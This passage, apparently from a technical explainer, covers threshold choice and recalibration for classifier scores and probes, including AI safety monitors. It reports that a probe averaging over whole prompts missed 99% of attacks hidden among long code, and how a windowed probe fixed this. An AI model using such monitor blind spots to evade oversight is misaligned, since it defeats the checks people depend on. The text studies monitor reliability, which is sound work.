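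Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds without converting scores to probabilities. On validation data, they weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic by 50 and the rate of missed attacks by 5. The best rule under these weights flags a prompt when its score is at least ten times as common among attacks as in ordinary traffic. A prompt exactly at that threshold has a 91% probability of being an attack if the data are balanced, but only about 1% if one prompt in a thousand is an attack. In the latter case, the weights would treat a miss as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

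A fixed threshold chosen this way doesn't require calibrated scores, because stretching all the scores would move the threshold with them. Calibration matters when costs differ between cases, when the base rate changes, or when a person has to interpret a score.

### What recalibration cannot fix

**Shifted inputs.** A correction is valid only for inputs like those used to fit it. Mishra and colleagues rewrote the same medical statements in different styles and found the cutoff score that best separated right answers from wrong ones in each style. For the probe on Llama-3-8B, the cutoff was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' language, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial language. Because the test sets were balanced, a statement scoring at the cutoff is roughly as likely to be right as wrong. A score of 0.30 therefore probably means a wrong answer in textbook prose but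 a right one in colloquial language.

New labels for each style could correct these cutoffs but not restore information the score has lost. On average, the textbook-trained probes scored a right answer higher than a wrong one 77.5% of the time. On questions from a different medical exam, this rate fell by 21 percentage points, to slightly better than chance. The best recalibration on that exam would report close to 50% for almost every answer.

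Google's linear probe had a similar problem with long prompts. It averaged its scores over the whole prompt, so a short request hidden among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code hardly changed the average. The probe missed 99% of these attacks. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that instead uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, and it missed 3%.

**Subgroups.** Suppose a monitor assigns 80% confidence to every case in two equally large groups, and is right on 95% of one group and 65% of the other. It is calibrated overall but underconfident on the first group and overconfident on the second. A correction based only on the score cannot fix this, because it adjusts both groups equally. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes fitting a separate Platt correction to each cluster of similar cases. This can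 remove such errors if the clusters match the groups, but each correction is noisier because it is fitted to fewer held-out labels.

The corrected probability is right on average but can be far off for individual inputs. In the worked example with an alignment of 0.6, inputs with a corrected probability of 68% have true scores with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8. For about a third of these inputs, the true probability is below 42% or above 92%.

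Similarly accurate models can reach different decisions about the same case. In Cavus's credit data, models with nearly the best accuracy disagreed with the best one on 13.8% of cases in the rarer class. Platt scaling reduced this to 8.4%.

Li and Sur's optimality theorem implies that no function of the existing score can reduce the scatter, so reducing it requires a better direction or additional features. McKenzie and colleagues' probes separated high-stakes from low-stakes texts better after further training on as few as 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting. A developer with few labels may gain more by using some of them to retrain the probe than by using them all to recalibrate it.
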